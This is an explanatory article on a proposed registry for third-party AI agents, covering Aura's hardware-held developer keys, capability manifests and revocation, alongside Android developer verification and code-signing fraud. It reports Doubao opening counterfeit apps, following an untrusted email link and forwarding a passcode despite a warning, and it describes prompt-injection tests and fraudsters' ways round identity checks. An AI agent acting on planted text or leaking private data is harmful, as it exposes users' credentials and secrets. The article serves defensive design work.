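# Registering and revoking third-party AI agents: hardware-held developer keys, capability manifests and a central registry

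## What the scheme is and where it comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly checking the state of a device or website, choosing a step and performing it. On a phone, an agent might book a train ticket, forward a message or pair headphones. Some phone agents come from the phone's maker, and others, called third-party agents, come from outside companies. Third-party agents present the maker with much the same problem as apps do. Somebody has to decide which companies may supply agents, what each agent may access, how the phone's owner can recognise it, and what happens when it does something it should not.

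In February 2026, Zou, Guo and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed a scheme for registering third-party AI agents in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*. The scheme is part of Aura, a design for a phone operating system with agents at its centre. A developer enrols with a central registry using a private signing key, the developer key, which is held in hardware and cannot be copied from it. The developer also declares the smallest set of permissions that the agent needs. The agent displays a short code so that users can recognise it. If the agent breaks its declared limits, the registry withdraws its credential, and phones then refuse to work with the agent.

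Few of the scheme's parts are new. App stores vet developers, phones refuse apps that lack a valid signature, and browsers warn about websites whose certificates have expired. This scheme differs because it registers agents. An ordinary app follows its code, while an agent's next step depends on how a language model interprets the text it reads, which a stranger may have written. Inspecting an agent before release therefore reveals less about how it will behave afterwards. That makes it more attractive to set an upper limit in advance on what the agent may do and have another component enforce it.

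### Agents that work through the screen

Many phone agents use the phone roughly as a person would. The agent takes a screenshot, a model that handles both images and text interprets it and selects where to tap or type, and the agent carries out the action. Some agents get this access through Android's debugging tools or its accessibility services, which exist to help disabled users. Others get it from the phone's maker, as privileged parts of the system. The main attraction of this method is that it needs no help from the apps the agent operates. But the screenshots capture the whole screen, so a private message that pops up during a ticket purchase also reaches the model.

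Doubao Mobile Assistant, from the Chinese company ByteDance, has the privileged kind of access. It can read the raw screen image, simulate touches, and run apps on a virtual display that the owner does not see. Zou and colleagues tested it without access to its code. They chose it because it is capable and deeply integrated into the phone, and they stress that they do not consider it uniquely insecure.

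The Doubao assistant identified apps by their icons, visible text, links and package names (the identifiers that Android apps carry), but it did not check their cryptographic signatures. When a user asked for WeChat or Gmail on a phone that held a counterfeit of each, Doubao opened the counterfeit. Anything it then typed there, such as a password, would have gone to whoever made the fake.

The apps could not recognise the agent. A simulated tap looks to an app like a tap from a finger, and the phone's operating system gives an agent no cryptographic way to prove what it is. Many apps have defences against malware that operates the screen, and those defences treat a legitimate assistant as an attack. An app's developer can therefore either relax the defences, which also lets real malware through, or block every agent. The companies behind large apps such as WeChat and Taobao have commercial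 reasons to prefer blocking.

Zou and colleagues use screenshots of the counterfeit-app cases to show that someone could fool the assistant this way, but they give no failure rate. The assistant also failed in a trial with a genuine email app. A user asked Doubao to check a recent email, and it tapped a link in the message without examining the address. When the link failed to open inside the email app, the assistant copied the address into a browser and opened it there. A registry that verifies the identity of apps and agents would not have prevented this, because the danger came from the content of the email.

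### How Aura divides the work

Aura replaces screen-based interaction between agent and app with three kinds of component that exchange structured messages.

The system agent is part of the operating system. It takes the user's request, breaks it into steps, chooses a helper for each step and tracks progress. The phone's maker grants it privileges, but it cannot operate another company's app directly. Third parties supply app agents to do that, and each one handles tasks within a single app or service. An app agent may be a plain tool that does no reasoning, such as a calculator or a booking interface, or it may contain a language model that plans its own steps. Each runs in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the phone, and receives only the details its task requires. A hotel agent, for example, receives the city and dates but not the rest of the user's screen.

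The agent kernel sits between all of these. It is a trusted component of the operating system, and every message between agents must pass through it. At start-up, code fixed in the chip checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program then checks the operating system and the agent kernel, using public keys that the manufacturer has fused into the hardware. If a check fails, the agent kernel does not load and the phone offers no agent functions.

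Once running, the kernel establishes which agent is calling and what that agent may do. It filters incoming text for private data and for prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or message in the hope that a model will obey it as an instruction. It marks remembered information that came from untrusted sources, so that it cannot end up in a payment or message unnoticed. It also pauses sensitive actions for checking and logs them on the phone. The registration scheme supplies the first of these functions, identity, and the others would still be needed if every agent on the phone were properly registered.

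Because of this division, Aura can reach only those services whose owners have written an app agent and registered it. Doubao, which reads the screen, can operate an app whose developer has done nothing to support it, although a blacklist keeps it out of some high-stakes apps, such as those for banking and instant messaging. Zou and colleagues expect companies to write and register agents because they could then compete to fulfil users' requests while keeping control of their own data, which they call the "Agent Economy". Their experiments provide no evidence for or against this forecast.

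### Hashes, signatures, certificates and secure hardware

The scheme uses a few standard cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a quite different hash, and nobody can in practice create a second file with the same hash. The hash of a key or credential can therefore serve as its fingerprint, short enough to display on a screen.

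A digital signature uses two matching keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a file, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key signed exactly this file. The check does not reveal who the holder is, so an authority that others already trust can sign a statement, called a certificate, that the public key belongs to a certain party. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the website named in the address bar.

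All of this fails if a thief copies the private key. Secure hardware is a chip, module or protected area of a processor that signs things with a key without releasing the key. Companies keep hardware security modules (HSMs) in data centres, many computers contain a small chip called a trusted platform module (TPM), and phone processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). An intruder who controls the surrounding computer may be able to request signatures for as long as the intrusion lasts, but cannot copy the key. Such hardware can often provide attestation, a signed statement about where a key resides or which software is running.

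Aura uses these tools at three points, with a different key at each. The developer key identifies the company and stays in the company's secure hardware. Each installed copy of an agent has its own key pair, which the phone generates in its protected area. The registry has a root key, and the phone's maker builds its public half into the start-up chain so that malicious software cannot substitute another registry undetected. The registry uses the root key to sign the agent identity card, which is in effect a certificate that links an agent's identifier and public key to the limits on what the agent may do.

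### The four-part rule

Data inside an app agent's sandbox stays there, which protects privacy but means that Aura's kernel and the rest of the system lack context. The system agent may therefore approve an instruction such as "post a comment" even when the post is hate speech or an offer of contraband. For this reason, Zou and colleagues add guidelines for app agent developers, the first of which is the registration rule.

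The scheme has four parts. First, every app agent must enter the system through the registry, and its developer must register it with a hardware-backed key. Second, the developer must declare a minimal capability boundary, the set of permissions and internet domains that the agent may not exceed, in a signed list called the capability manifest. Third, the agent should show the fingerprint of its identity card in its own interface, so that users and the operating system can verify that it is genuine and registered. Fourth, if the agent misbehaves, the registry revokes (withdraws) its card. Zou and colleagues give the examples of exceeding the declared limits and getting around the agent kernel.

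The sentence that introduces the guidelines calls them "mandatory" but only "encourage[s]" that each app agent follow them. How binding they are under the architecture varies by requirement. Registration is compulsory in practice, because the kernel honours only cards signed by the registry and an agent without one cannot take part. The manifest is compulsory too, since its contents go into the card. The registry checks the request against the platform's policies and would, for example, refuse a calculator's request for camera access. Whether a manifest is truly *minimal* is harder to judge than whether it breaks a policy.

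The fingerprint has no comparable backing. Zou and colleagues write "should" here where they wrote "must" before, and they describe no check that an agent displays the correct code. The revocation rule sets a penalty but does not specify who establishes that a violation took place or whether the developer may contest the finding. It also mentions only the agent's card. Each card in Aura belongs to one combination of developer, app and user account, so a popular agent would have a great many. The rule leaves open whether a developer whose agent commits a violation loses the right to register others.

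An invented hotel-booking agent shows how the parts are meant to fit together. Its developer, Larkstay, opens an account with the registry, which vets the company, and generates a developer key in a hardware module at its own data centre. Larkstay then writes a manifest stating that the agent may read the phone's location, start a payment and contact two internet domains, one for Larkstay's booking server and one for a payment processor, and signs it with the developer key. When a user called Mei installs the agent, her phone creates a fresh key pair in its protected area and sends the public key to the registry with the signed manifest. The registry checks the signature, compares the manifest with platform policy and returns an identity card. Mei asks her phone for a room in Chengdu on Friday. The system agent passes on the city and date, the agent kernel checks the card and opens a session,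 and Larkstay's agent shows the card's fingerprint while it searches. When the agent tries to pay, the kernel pauses the payment and asks Mei for permission. Some months later, Larkstay issues an update that tries to read Mei's contacts and send them to an advertising company. The manifest lists neither the contacts nor the advertiser's domain, so the kernel refuses both requests and warns Mei. If she sends the phone's record of the attempts to the registry and the registry judges them a violation, it revokes the cards of Larkstay's agent. Phones that receive the revocation stop accepting the cards, so their system agents can no longer call Larkstay's agent.

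### Aura's test

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with Doubao's standard mode and its Pro mode, which reasons at greater length on remote servers. They drew 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a public set of tests for phone agents. Thirty-five were routine jobs, such as setting an alarm or booking a ticket, used to measure whether the agent was useful. The other 45 carried a high risk of harm. Ten of those hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and the rest concerned private information, offensive content, bias and ethical compliance. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the harmful instruction.

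| | Doubao, standard | Doubao, Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks completed (of 35) | 26 (74.3%) | 27 (77.1%) | 33 (94.3%) |
| Successful attacks (of 45) | 19 (42.2%) | 18 (40.0%) | 2 (4.4%) |
| Average time per task | about 441 s | about 513 s | about 69 s |

The gap in successful attacks is too wide for chance to explain. Two failures in 45 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about half a per cent to 15 per cent, and even the top of that range lies far below either Doubao mode. (The paper's introduction gives Doubao's rate as "over 50%", which does not match its own results; the abstract's "about 40%" does.)

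The cause of the gap is much less certain, because the two systems differed in nearly everything. Doubao was a commercial product operating real screens, while Aura ran on a simulated phone. Google's Gemini-3-Flash ran both Aura's system agent and its app agents, and the app agents called mock interfaces that the researchers had written. Some of Aura's advantage comes directly from using those interfaces. In one task, Doubao had to pair a Bluetooth device from a list that kept refreshing while the model was still determining where to tap. An interface that returns a result removes that difficulty. Real companies' interfaces would return errors and ambiguous answers more often than mock ones do, and the test does not show how Aura would handle them.

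For the registration rule, the types of harmful task matter more than the totals, and none of the categories concerns impersonation. Both Doubao modes resisted all ten tasks with hidden instructions, so they differed only on tasks that called for judgement about content. The standard mode failed 9 of 15 tasks on ethical compliance and 7 of 13 on private information, while Pro failed 10 and 5 respectively.

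In the cases that Zou and colleagues describe in detail, the defences also did not depend on who registered the agent or where the developer keeps a key. When a user asked for help completing a memo that turned out to describe how to make an illegal chemical, Aura's content filter and the component that compares actions with intentions stopped the task. In another case, a memo contained a passcode and a warning not to share it. Doubao forwarded the passcode anyway, while Aura's kernel detected the conflict and blocked the message. When a user asked for an approving comment under a hateful post, the social media app agent itself refused.

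The researchers also did not run Aura with the identity layer switched off, so they did not measure how much that layer contributes. They did not repeat the counterfeit WeChat and Gmail trial on Aura. They did not test whether an impostor could enrol as a developer, ask users to compare fingerprints, or measure how long phones took to react after the registry revoked a card. The case for the identity layer therefore rests on its design. If the registry vets honestly and the kernel works as described, a counterfeit cannot present the genuine agent's card, because it cannot make the phone use the matching private key. This cryptographic argument is sound for copies of a registered identity, but it does not cover a fraudster who registers their own agent under a similar name.

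Zou and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 11 February 2026. The revised version has a new subtitle and a closing remark on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that gives language models direct access to a computer's command line. The registration rule and the test results are the same in both.

### InterSAGE and AgentKernel

Members of the same group have since extended the scheme beyond the phone. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the registry, identity card, capability boundary and revocation to agents of different organisations that deal with one another over the internet. It adds the agent's operator to the card and makes secure hardware optional, and revoking an agent also revokes every agent it has created to work on its behalf. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the registry and cards, but extends the kernel to agents in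 general, including coding assistants, and enforces the limits on the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves performance measurements to later work, and *AgentKernel* offers a security analysis without an experiment, so Aura's 80 tasks remain the only test in the series.

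## Registering the developer: identity checks and a key held in hardware

Before Larkstay, the invented hotel company, can submit a manifest for its booking agent, the registry has to establish who Larkstay is and which key belongs to it. Two existing systems do much of this on a large scale. Google now checks the identity of Android developers, and the companies that issue signing certificates for Windows software have required hardware-held keys since 2023. Android's scheme is too new to have a track record against fraud, but code signing's record suggests that criminals mostly get trusted keys by registering under false identities, which secure hardware does little to stop.

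### Enrolment step by step

Larkstay first opens an account with the registry. Whoever controls that account can later add keys and submit manifests in the company's name, so the login is about as sensitive as the key.

The registry then checks the company's identity by asking for outside evidence, such as incorporation papers, a tax letter or a business number, and comparing it with what the applicant entered. A match shows that a company of that name exists and that the applicant can produce its papers, but not how the company will behave.

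Next, an engineer at Larkstay uses the hardware module to create the developer key. The module generates the public and private halves internally, marks the private half as non-exportable and releases only the public half. If the engineer had created the key on a laptop and then moved it into the module, a copy could remain on the laptop's disk.

The registry cannot tell from the public key where the private key is stored, so it asks for attestation. The module signs a statement that it generated the key and will not release it, using a separate key that the manufacturer has certified. The registry therefore relies on the manufacturer's word rather than Larkstay's. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, notes that some platforms do not attest to outsiders where a key is stored. On those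 platforms, a registrar has only the applicant's word, because an ordinary software key could produce the same exchange.

Anyone who obtains an attestation file can present it, so the registry also needs proof of possession of the private key. It sends a new random number each time, the module signs the number, and the registry checks the signature against the attested public key. A recording of an earlier exchange fails this check because it contains a signature on a different number.

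Finally, the registry records the verified name, the public key and the hardware evidence in its database, and searches it for earlier entries for the same company, person or device. Without that search, a banned developer could register again.

### How Android verifies developers

The largest working example is Android developer verification. Google's *Frequently asked questions* describe its purpose as accountability, since verifying identities makes it harder for developers to quickly release another harmful app after Google takes one down. The scheme covers certified Android devices on version 7 or later. Google verifies only who the developer is and collects no information about what the app contains or does.

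An individual who wants to distribute apps widely pays $25 and submits a government photo ID and proof of address, according to Google's *Register for full distribution*. The applicant also confirms an email address and phone number with one-time codes. An organisation must submit official documents, verify its website through Google, and provide a D-U-N-S number. Dun & Bradstreet issues this nine-digit business identifier for free, but it can take up to 28 days to arrive.

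The developer then registers each app's package name. Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* requires the name and the SHA-256 fingerprint of the app's signing certificate (SHA-256 is a widely used hash function). If the name is already in use, the developer must also prove control of the private key. Google issues a short text snippet tied to the developer's account, and the developer puts it inside an app file, signs the file and uploads it. Without the snippet, an impostor could download somebody else's app, which already carries a valid signature, and upload it as proof.

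Google's *Registering Android package names* requires only the public certificate, not a signed file, for a package name that no Android device has seen before. A developer could therefore enter another company's certificate, but could not sign an app to match it. Some developers have handed their signing key to a store such as Samsung's Galaxy Store. They upload the app to the store, download the signed copy, and send that copy to Google. This proves that they have access to the store's signing service, but the store holds the key.

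When two developers use the same package name, Google gives priority to the one whose key accounts for more than half of all known installs. If nobody has a majority, any developer whose key has at least 50 installs may register the name, and if nobody reaches 50, the first to apply gets it. Everyone else has to choose another name or request an exception. Counting installs is a reasonable way to identify the genuine developer of a popular app, but it is less reliable for a small open-source app, because if somebody repackaged the app and the copy got more installs than the original, the copier's key would have priority.

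Android, the largest scheme now running, is less strict than the Aura rule because it does not require the signing key to be in hardware. Google "strongly recommend[s]" a secure key management solution, but its registration steps require only a fingerprint and, for names already in use, a signed file. Neither shows where the key is stored, and Google does not ask for attestation at any step.

The checks took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from seven stores, including Google Play, Galaxy Store and Xiaomi's GetApps (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). In November, Google announced the next stage in *Expanding Android developer verification in 2027*. The checks will extend to every country from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and widening over several months to every source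 of apps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Developers have registered millions of apps, which by Google's count make up more than 99% of Android installs worldwide. That figure is weighted by popularity, so it does not show how many small developers have stayed out. It also does not show whether fewer people are falling for malicious apps.

Students and hobbyists can avoid both the fee and the government ID. Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices* describes a free account whose apps can reach up to 50 devices. The owner of each device must authorise it through a QR code or link. Account holders must still have a Google payments profile with a legal name and address, but they do not have to support these with an official document.

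Phone owners can still install an app from an unverified developer through a procedure called the advanced flow. The owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and logs in again. The restart cuts off any phone call or remote-access session that a scammer might be using. After 24 hours the owner confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN and allows such apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google chose the wait because fraudsters on a live call rely on urgency. Installations from a computer through Android's debugging tool skip all of this. Many Android enthusiasts consider the procedure excessive. Aura has no equivalent procedure for running unregistered agents, since its agent kernel refuses any agent without a card from the registry.

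### What a hardware key does and does not stop

If Larkstay kept its developer key in a file, an intruder who copied the file could sign manifests from anywhere until somebody noticed. With a hardware module, an intruder can still sign manifests while they have access to Larkstay's systems, but the misuse ends when the company removes the intruder, and the module's log may show what it signed in the meantime.

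A dishonest developer doesn't need to steal a key. If the people behind Larkstay are fraudsters, the module will still sign their manifests correctly and the attestation will be true.

Someone who buys or hijacks Larkstay's registry account can also get around the module by generating a key in their own genuine hardware and adding it to the account. Every cryptographic check succeeds because the key and the hardware are real. Only the link between the key and the company is false, and that link depends on the account login.

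A compromised build system is harder to notice. Companies usually have an automated server build new versions of a program and send them for signing, and malware on that server can alter the agent before it is signed. The module typically receives only a hash of the file, so it cannot check the contents. Drake describes the same problem with agents' own keys, where malware on the legitimate machine may be able to use the protected key and act as that agent.

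### The record in code signing

Developers of Windows software already get a code-signing certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks their identity and confirms that their key belongs to them. Windows then shows the developer as verified, so malware signed with such a certificate raises no warning. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for these certificates.

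Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) explains that developers with ordinary code signing certificates could once generate their keys in software, which made the keys easy to pass around. Since 1 June 2023 they have had to generate and store the key in a hardware module that meets a recognised security standard. The CA/Browser Forum ballot that introduced the rule (2022) also allows cloud services that keep the key in such a module. The certificate authority must verify the arrangement, for example through attestation by the module or a report from an approved auditor who watched the developer create the key.

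*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of code-signing abuse. The researchers collected 3.2 million signed Windows programs that were malicious or unwanted, dating from 2006 to 2024, and traced them to 43,286 certificates. Many of the signatures were crude copies that Windows would reject. But recognised authorities had issued 23,252 of the certificates, and the researchers could work out how criminals had obtained 602 of those.

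| How the criminals obtained the certificate | Certificates | Programs signed | Programs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole a key or got into the signing machine | 284 | 21,991 | 77 |
| Used the identity of a real company or person | 193 | 3,070 | 16 |
| Invented an identity, such as a shell company | 125 | 1,480 | 12 |

False identities account for slightly more than half of the 602. Stolen keys signed far more programs each, which may be because criminals got more use out of an established company's certificate before anyone acted. The table cannot measure the effect of the hardware rule. Only about the last 16 months of the 18-year collection fall after June 2023, and the category for stolen keys combines copying a key, which hardware prevents, with breaking into the signing machine, which hardware does not prevent. The 602 are also under 3% of the certificates that recognised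 authorities had issued, so they may not be typical of the rest.

The CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025) record more recent testimony from a question-and-answer session. The unnamed speakers described their experience but presented no measurements. They agreed that hardware tokens had made theft considerably harder, and described it as relatively rare and mostly the work of well-resourced groups. Large campaigns need a steady supply of new certificates, and attackers cannot count on stealing enough. Instead, they usually set up a shell company, or take over a dormant one in a country where company records are easy to change, and apply for a certificate in its name.

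The same speakers explained how criminals adapt. They send taxis or couriers to collect tokens, pay people to receive deliveries, or choose cloud-held keys to avoid the physical token. Video interviews reduced abuse until criminals hired "identity mules" to appear on camera, and investigators noticed different applicants in front of the same background. Some certificate authorities apply extra checks to companies less than three years old, so some shell companies wait until they are three and then apply for many certificates at once. The speakers also discussed services that scan a program for malware before signing it, which could help with a compromised build system. Criminals already evade such scans by signing a harmless-looking program that downloads the malicious part later. An AI agent would evade them even more easily, since text that it reads after release can change what it does.

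In April 2026, attackers got around the hardware rule by breaching DigiCert, a certificate authority. They infected a support employee's computer and reached an internal portal that displayed initialisation codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. A code and an approved order were enough to obtain the certificate, according to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*. The attackers did not need to extract a key from any customer's token, and the identity checks had worked, since the customers were genuine. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and explicitly linked 27 of them to the attackers, according to Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident*. Outside reports had identified 11. The security firm Expel later attributed the breach to part of GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese cybercrime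 group, according to The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026).

An agent registry would face the same risk, because it would also have support staff, half-finished applications and temporary codes. If anyone holding a code can complete an enrolment, proof of possession no longer shows that the key belongs to the approved applicant. The registry would therefore have to tie each approved application to a key the applicant has already proved is theirs.

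### When a banned developer comes back

Revoking a developer's registration works as a deterrent only if coming back costs more than it brings in. Suppose that each application costs C, which includes the fee, the documents, any hardware and the pay of an identity mule. The registry accepts such applications with probability p. An accepted identity then earns G per day for T days, until the registry bans it. Applying again is worthwhile when

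p × G × T > C

A fraudster who earns $300 a day (an illustrative figure) would recover Android's $25 fee in two hours, if that were the only cost and every application succeeded. The fee therefore deters almost nobody. The identity documents matter more, because a person has only one legal identity of their own and after the first ban has to borrow, buy or steal another. Prices for false developer identities are hard to find, but Paganini (2017) reported in *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* that criminals could buy stolen certificates for up to $1,200. At that price, the fraudster would break even after four days, or eight if the registry rejected half the applications.

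Catching fraud quickly is therefore as useful as keeping fraudsters out. If the registry banned the $1,200 identity after a single day, the fraudster would lose $900 on it. The speakers at the CA/Browser Forum similarly thought that no realistic identity check would exclude a well-funded group, and that fast detection and revocation were critical. Yet certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the malware-signing certificates that Zhao and colleagues examined.

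The registry can also raise the fraudster's costs by linking identities that belong to the same people. Suppose the fraudster buys five identities in advance for $6,000. If a complaint about one leads the registry to the other four before they have earned anything, that one has to survive for 20 days to cover the whole purchase. Certificate authorities do this within their own records, where shared contact details often lead them from one reported certificate to several more. But they normally don't hear when a competitor revokes a certificate, and criminals take advantage of that. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 clusters in which one entity had obtained several certificates under identical or slightly altered names, sometimes from different authorities. A single registry for all agents would at least have a record of every application and ban.

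Honest developers pay C as well, though usually only once. A company with years of income ahead of it can absorb a cost that would ruin a fraudster who has to pay it every week, but a student who gives an app away cannot, so raising C drives out harmless people too. Google's limited accounts are free and lower G instead, since an app that can reach only 50 devices is nearly worthless for spreading advertising software. The cap does less against a fraudster who empties bank accounts, because one victim may be worth thousands of dollars. A tight capability manifest also lowers G, since an agent that can reach only a booking server and a payment processor has less to steal and fewer places to send it.

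Rules that raise costs can also remove clues that investigators use. In one speaker's data, about 95% of abused certificates were valid for only one year. Criminals expected revocation and saw no point in paying for three years, while legitimate companies often bought three-year certificates, so a short certificate was a useful warning sign. Encryption Consulting's *Understanding the CA/Browser Forum Code Signing Requirements* notes that since 1 March 2026 no certificate may last longer than 460 days. The cap changes little for criminals who were already buying one-year certificates, but legitimate companies now have to buy short ones too, so investigators can no longer treat a short certificate as a warning sign.

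### One identity per device

Drake's proposal makes extra identities expensive by tying each one to a physical object. Unlike Aura, it registers the agent rather than the company behind it, but a registry could apply the same method to developer keys. The proposal is an individual draft in its sixth version, dated 27 October 2026, and the IETF has not adopted it.

The method relies on a secret seed inside a computer's TPM chip. The chip always derives the same key from this seed, called the endorsement key, which the manufacturer has certified. The registrar, a company that enrols agents on behalf of the central registry, checks the manufacturer's certificate and encrypts a random secret with the endorsement key. Only that chip can recover the secret, which it does not release to the rest of the computer.

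The registrar then has the chip create two keys from fixed templates. The chip authenticates its replies with a code computed from the secret, so the registrar knows they came from this chip unaltered. The first key must be identical to the certified endorsement key. The second is a new key that the agent will use for signing. The registrar hashes the endorsement key into a fingerprint, and the central registry refuses the enrolment if that fingerprint already belongs to another identity. A physical security token, such as a USB key, can replace the chip, in which case the registrar uses its manufacturer-attested serial number.

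This check requires a separate chip or token for each identity, which makes mass registration expensive but barely affects fraud that earns a lot per identity. If a token costs $50, ten thousand identities cost $500,000, enough to discourage anyone who wants a crowd of fake agents to post reviews or use up free trials. But a fraudster who earns $300 a day from each identity recovers the price of its token in four hours.

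Drake grades identities by the evidence behind them, which puts shared and rented hardware at a disadvantage. A server that runs 200 agents normally has one TPM, so it can support only one identity in the top grade. The other 199 agents each need their own token or must accept a lower grade. Keys in a cloud service get a lower grade however well the provider guards them, because the provider can create as many as it likes. An expensive hardware module in a data centre does not qualify for the top grade either, unless there is proof that each identity has its own physical unit. Larkstay's developer key would probably rank below one on a cheap token in a desk drawer. The top grade certifies scarcity as well as protection, so a company that relied on the grade as a general measure of security would be misled.

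The scheme works worst for second-hand hardware. The registry never releases a chip's fingerprint, even after the owner retires the identity, because the chip could then back a second identity. Someone who buys a used laptop whose TPM has already backed an identity can enrol only in the lower grades. If the seller forgot to disable the old link, the buyer can sign as the seller's agent. If a registrar mistakenly reserves a chip for the wrong key, the rightful owner can never enrol that chip. Since the central registry sees only the fingerprints that registrars send, a dishonest registrar could invent them and sell top-grade identities that no hardware backs. Drake's remedies are audits and the loss of accreditation.

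Drake runs a beta version at 1id.com, his own registrar. The beta still uses an earlier TPM procedure, and he has tried the one described here on four chips. Unlike Aura's registry, his cannot withdraw an identity as a punishment. Each service decides for itself which agents to turn away, so the hardware limit makes it more expensive for a banned agent to return but does not enforce the ban.

### Lost keys, new keys and quantum computers

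Because nobody can copy a key held in hardware, the developer cannot back it up in the ordinary way. If Larkstay's module fails and the company has enrolled no other key, it can no longer sign a manifest. Android developers face a similar problem, even though Android does not require them to hold keys in hardware. Google warns that a developer who loses a signing key cannot register the packages that depend on it, although one package may have several registered keys.

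Drake recommends enrolling a spare device in advance and keeping it somewhere safe, because an agent that loses its only device permanently loses control of its identity. He allows no exception, since an attacker could otherwise claim to have lost a device and enrol a new one under the victim's identity. A registry that identifies developers by their legal documents could let Larkstay prove its identity again, but shell companies and identity mules are good at producing that sort of evidence. A sensible compromise would be to require two hardware keys at enrolment and treat recovery by documents as a new application, with a delay and a notice to every contact on file.

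Planned replacement is easier because the old key can sign the new one. Android apps can carry a signing lineage, a chain in which each key signs its successor, so phones accept updates signed with the latest key. Google Play will start prompting developers to upgrade their keys at least every two years, according to Google's *Security for the Quantum Era*.

Quantum computers are one reason for the prompts. A large enough one could calculate a private key from its public key for the signature methods now in common use. Secure hardware does not protect against this, because the attacker does not need access to the module. Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that researchers believe such a machine could not solve. Android 17 supports ML-DSA, a post-quantum method that the US standards agency NIST has adopted.

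Under Google's *APK signature scheme v3.2*, Android apps will move to post-quantum signatures by carrying a pair of signatures, one of the older kind and one post-quantum. A phone with Android 17 checks both and rejects the app if either fails, so a forger would have to break both methods. The two new keys must share the app's existing lineage, which shows that the change comes from the app's owner. Phones with Android 16 or earlier ignore the pair, so the app must also carry a signature made with a single older key. The block holding that older signature records that the pair must be present, so newer phones reject the app if an attacker strips out the pair and leaves only the weaker signature.

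During the changeover, Google advises developers to allow a return to the original key if something goes wrong. While they allow this, anyone who holds the original key can still use it to gain access, so Google recommends removing the option once the new arrangement has proved stable.

Hardware complicates the switch to post-quantum signatures. A module that cannot compute ML-DSA signatures needs an update or a replacement, and its existing key cannot be used for another type of signature, so the developer has to enrol a new one. Google makes this simple for developers who let Google Play sign their apps. It generates the new keys and keeps them in its cloud key service, but this means Google controls the key that identifies the developer. Drake's procedure requires a 2,048-bit RSA key in the TPM, which is an older method, and he claims no post-quantum security for the procedure. He plans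 to enrol new hardware alongside the old and then retire the old.

Both plans have the old key authorise the new one, so developers have to enrol their post-quantum keys while the old signatures are still trustworthy. Once an attacker can forge the old key's signature, the attacker can approve a replacement of their own, and this would look like a routine key change. The registry would then have only documents with which to check a developer's identity.

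## Declaring what an agent may do: the capability manifest

Once the registry has Larkstay's developer key on file, the company can submit a capability manifest, the signed list of everything its booking agent may ever use. Phone apps have worked this way for years, but it is harder to tell whether an agent's list is complete, because the developer doesn't know in advance which tasks people will give the agent. So far, most people who publish add-on skills for agents declare nothing, and most existing declarations are wrong, although software that reads the code can draft a fairly accurate list.

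### What a manifest contains

Zou and colleagues write the capability boundary as S_max. If P is the set of permissions in the manifest and D the set of internet domains, then

S_max = P ∪ D

The list of domains must be finite, so a developer cannot simply enter "any website".

A manifest for Larkstay's agent might look like this (the layout and names are invented):

```
agent:        Larkstay Hotel Booking, version 3.2
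purpose:      find and book hotel rooms
permissions:  location.read
              payment.start
domains:      api.larkstay.example
              pay.cardbridge.example
code hash:    SHA-256 9f2c...e41a
signature:    5b70...c8d3 (Larkstay developer key)
```

The signature covers every line above it. The code hash ties the list to one version of the program. Aura leaves the code out of S_max and ties it to the identity card through the app's code signature instead. In InterSAGE, the registry checks a hash of the agent's code when it issues the card. The purpose line does not restrict the agent, but a reviewer needs it to judge whether the permissions are reasonable.

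*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller manifest for a public registry of agents. Developers would also list the kinds of input and output the agent handles, the protocols it uses and every component it depends on. The proposal is modelled on Android's app manifest and is meant to let software flag agents with excessive permissions before anybody adopts them. The list of components is a useful addition because Larkstay's agent can start to behave differently if a library it downloads changes, even when Larkstay itself has changed nothing.

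### What the registry checks

The registry first checks the signature against the developer key on file. It then compares the requested limits with the most that the developer has declared for the agent. These can differ because, in InterSAGE, the company that runs an agent need not be the one that wrote it. The developer declares a maximum, S_declared, the operator chooses the part it wants, and the registry signs the result only if

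S_max ⊆ S_declared

Suppose a travel agency runs Larkstay's agent for business customers and bills them monthly, so the agent doesn't need to start payments. The agency can drop that permission, but it cannot add access to contacts, which the developer's manifest doesn't include. Software can check this automatically by comparing the agency's list of permissions with the developer's. This check doesn't stop a developer from requesting more permissions than the agent needs, because the developer writes the list that limits the agency's.

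Only the next check, whether the permissions fit the agent's purpose, addresses developers who ask for more access than their agent needs. It would catch the calculator that requests camera access, but Zou and colleagues give no procedure for less obvious cases. A hotel agent that requests calendar access might use it to gather data or to avoid booking a room on the wrong night. The applicant also writes the purpose line, so Larkstay could make access to photos and contacts look more plausible by describing its agent as a "travel and lifestyle assistant". A registry would probably need standard sets of permissions for common kinds of agent, with a human reviewer for anything beyond them.

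### Tags, skills and tools

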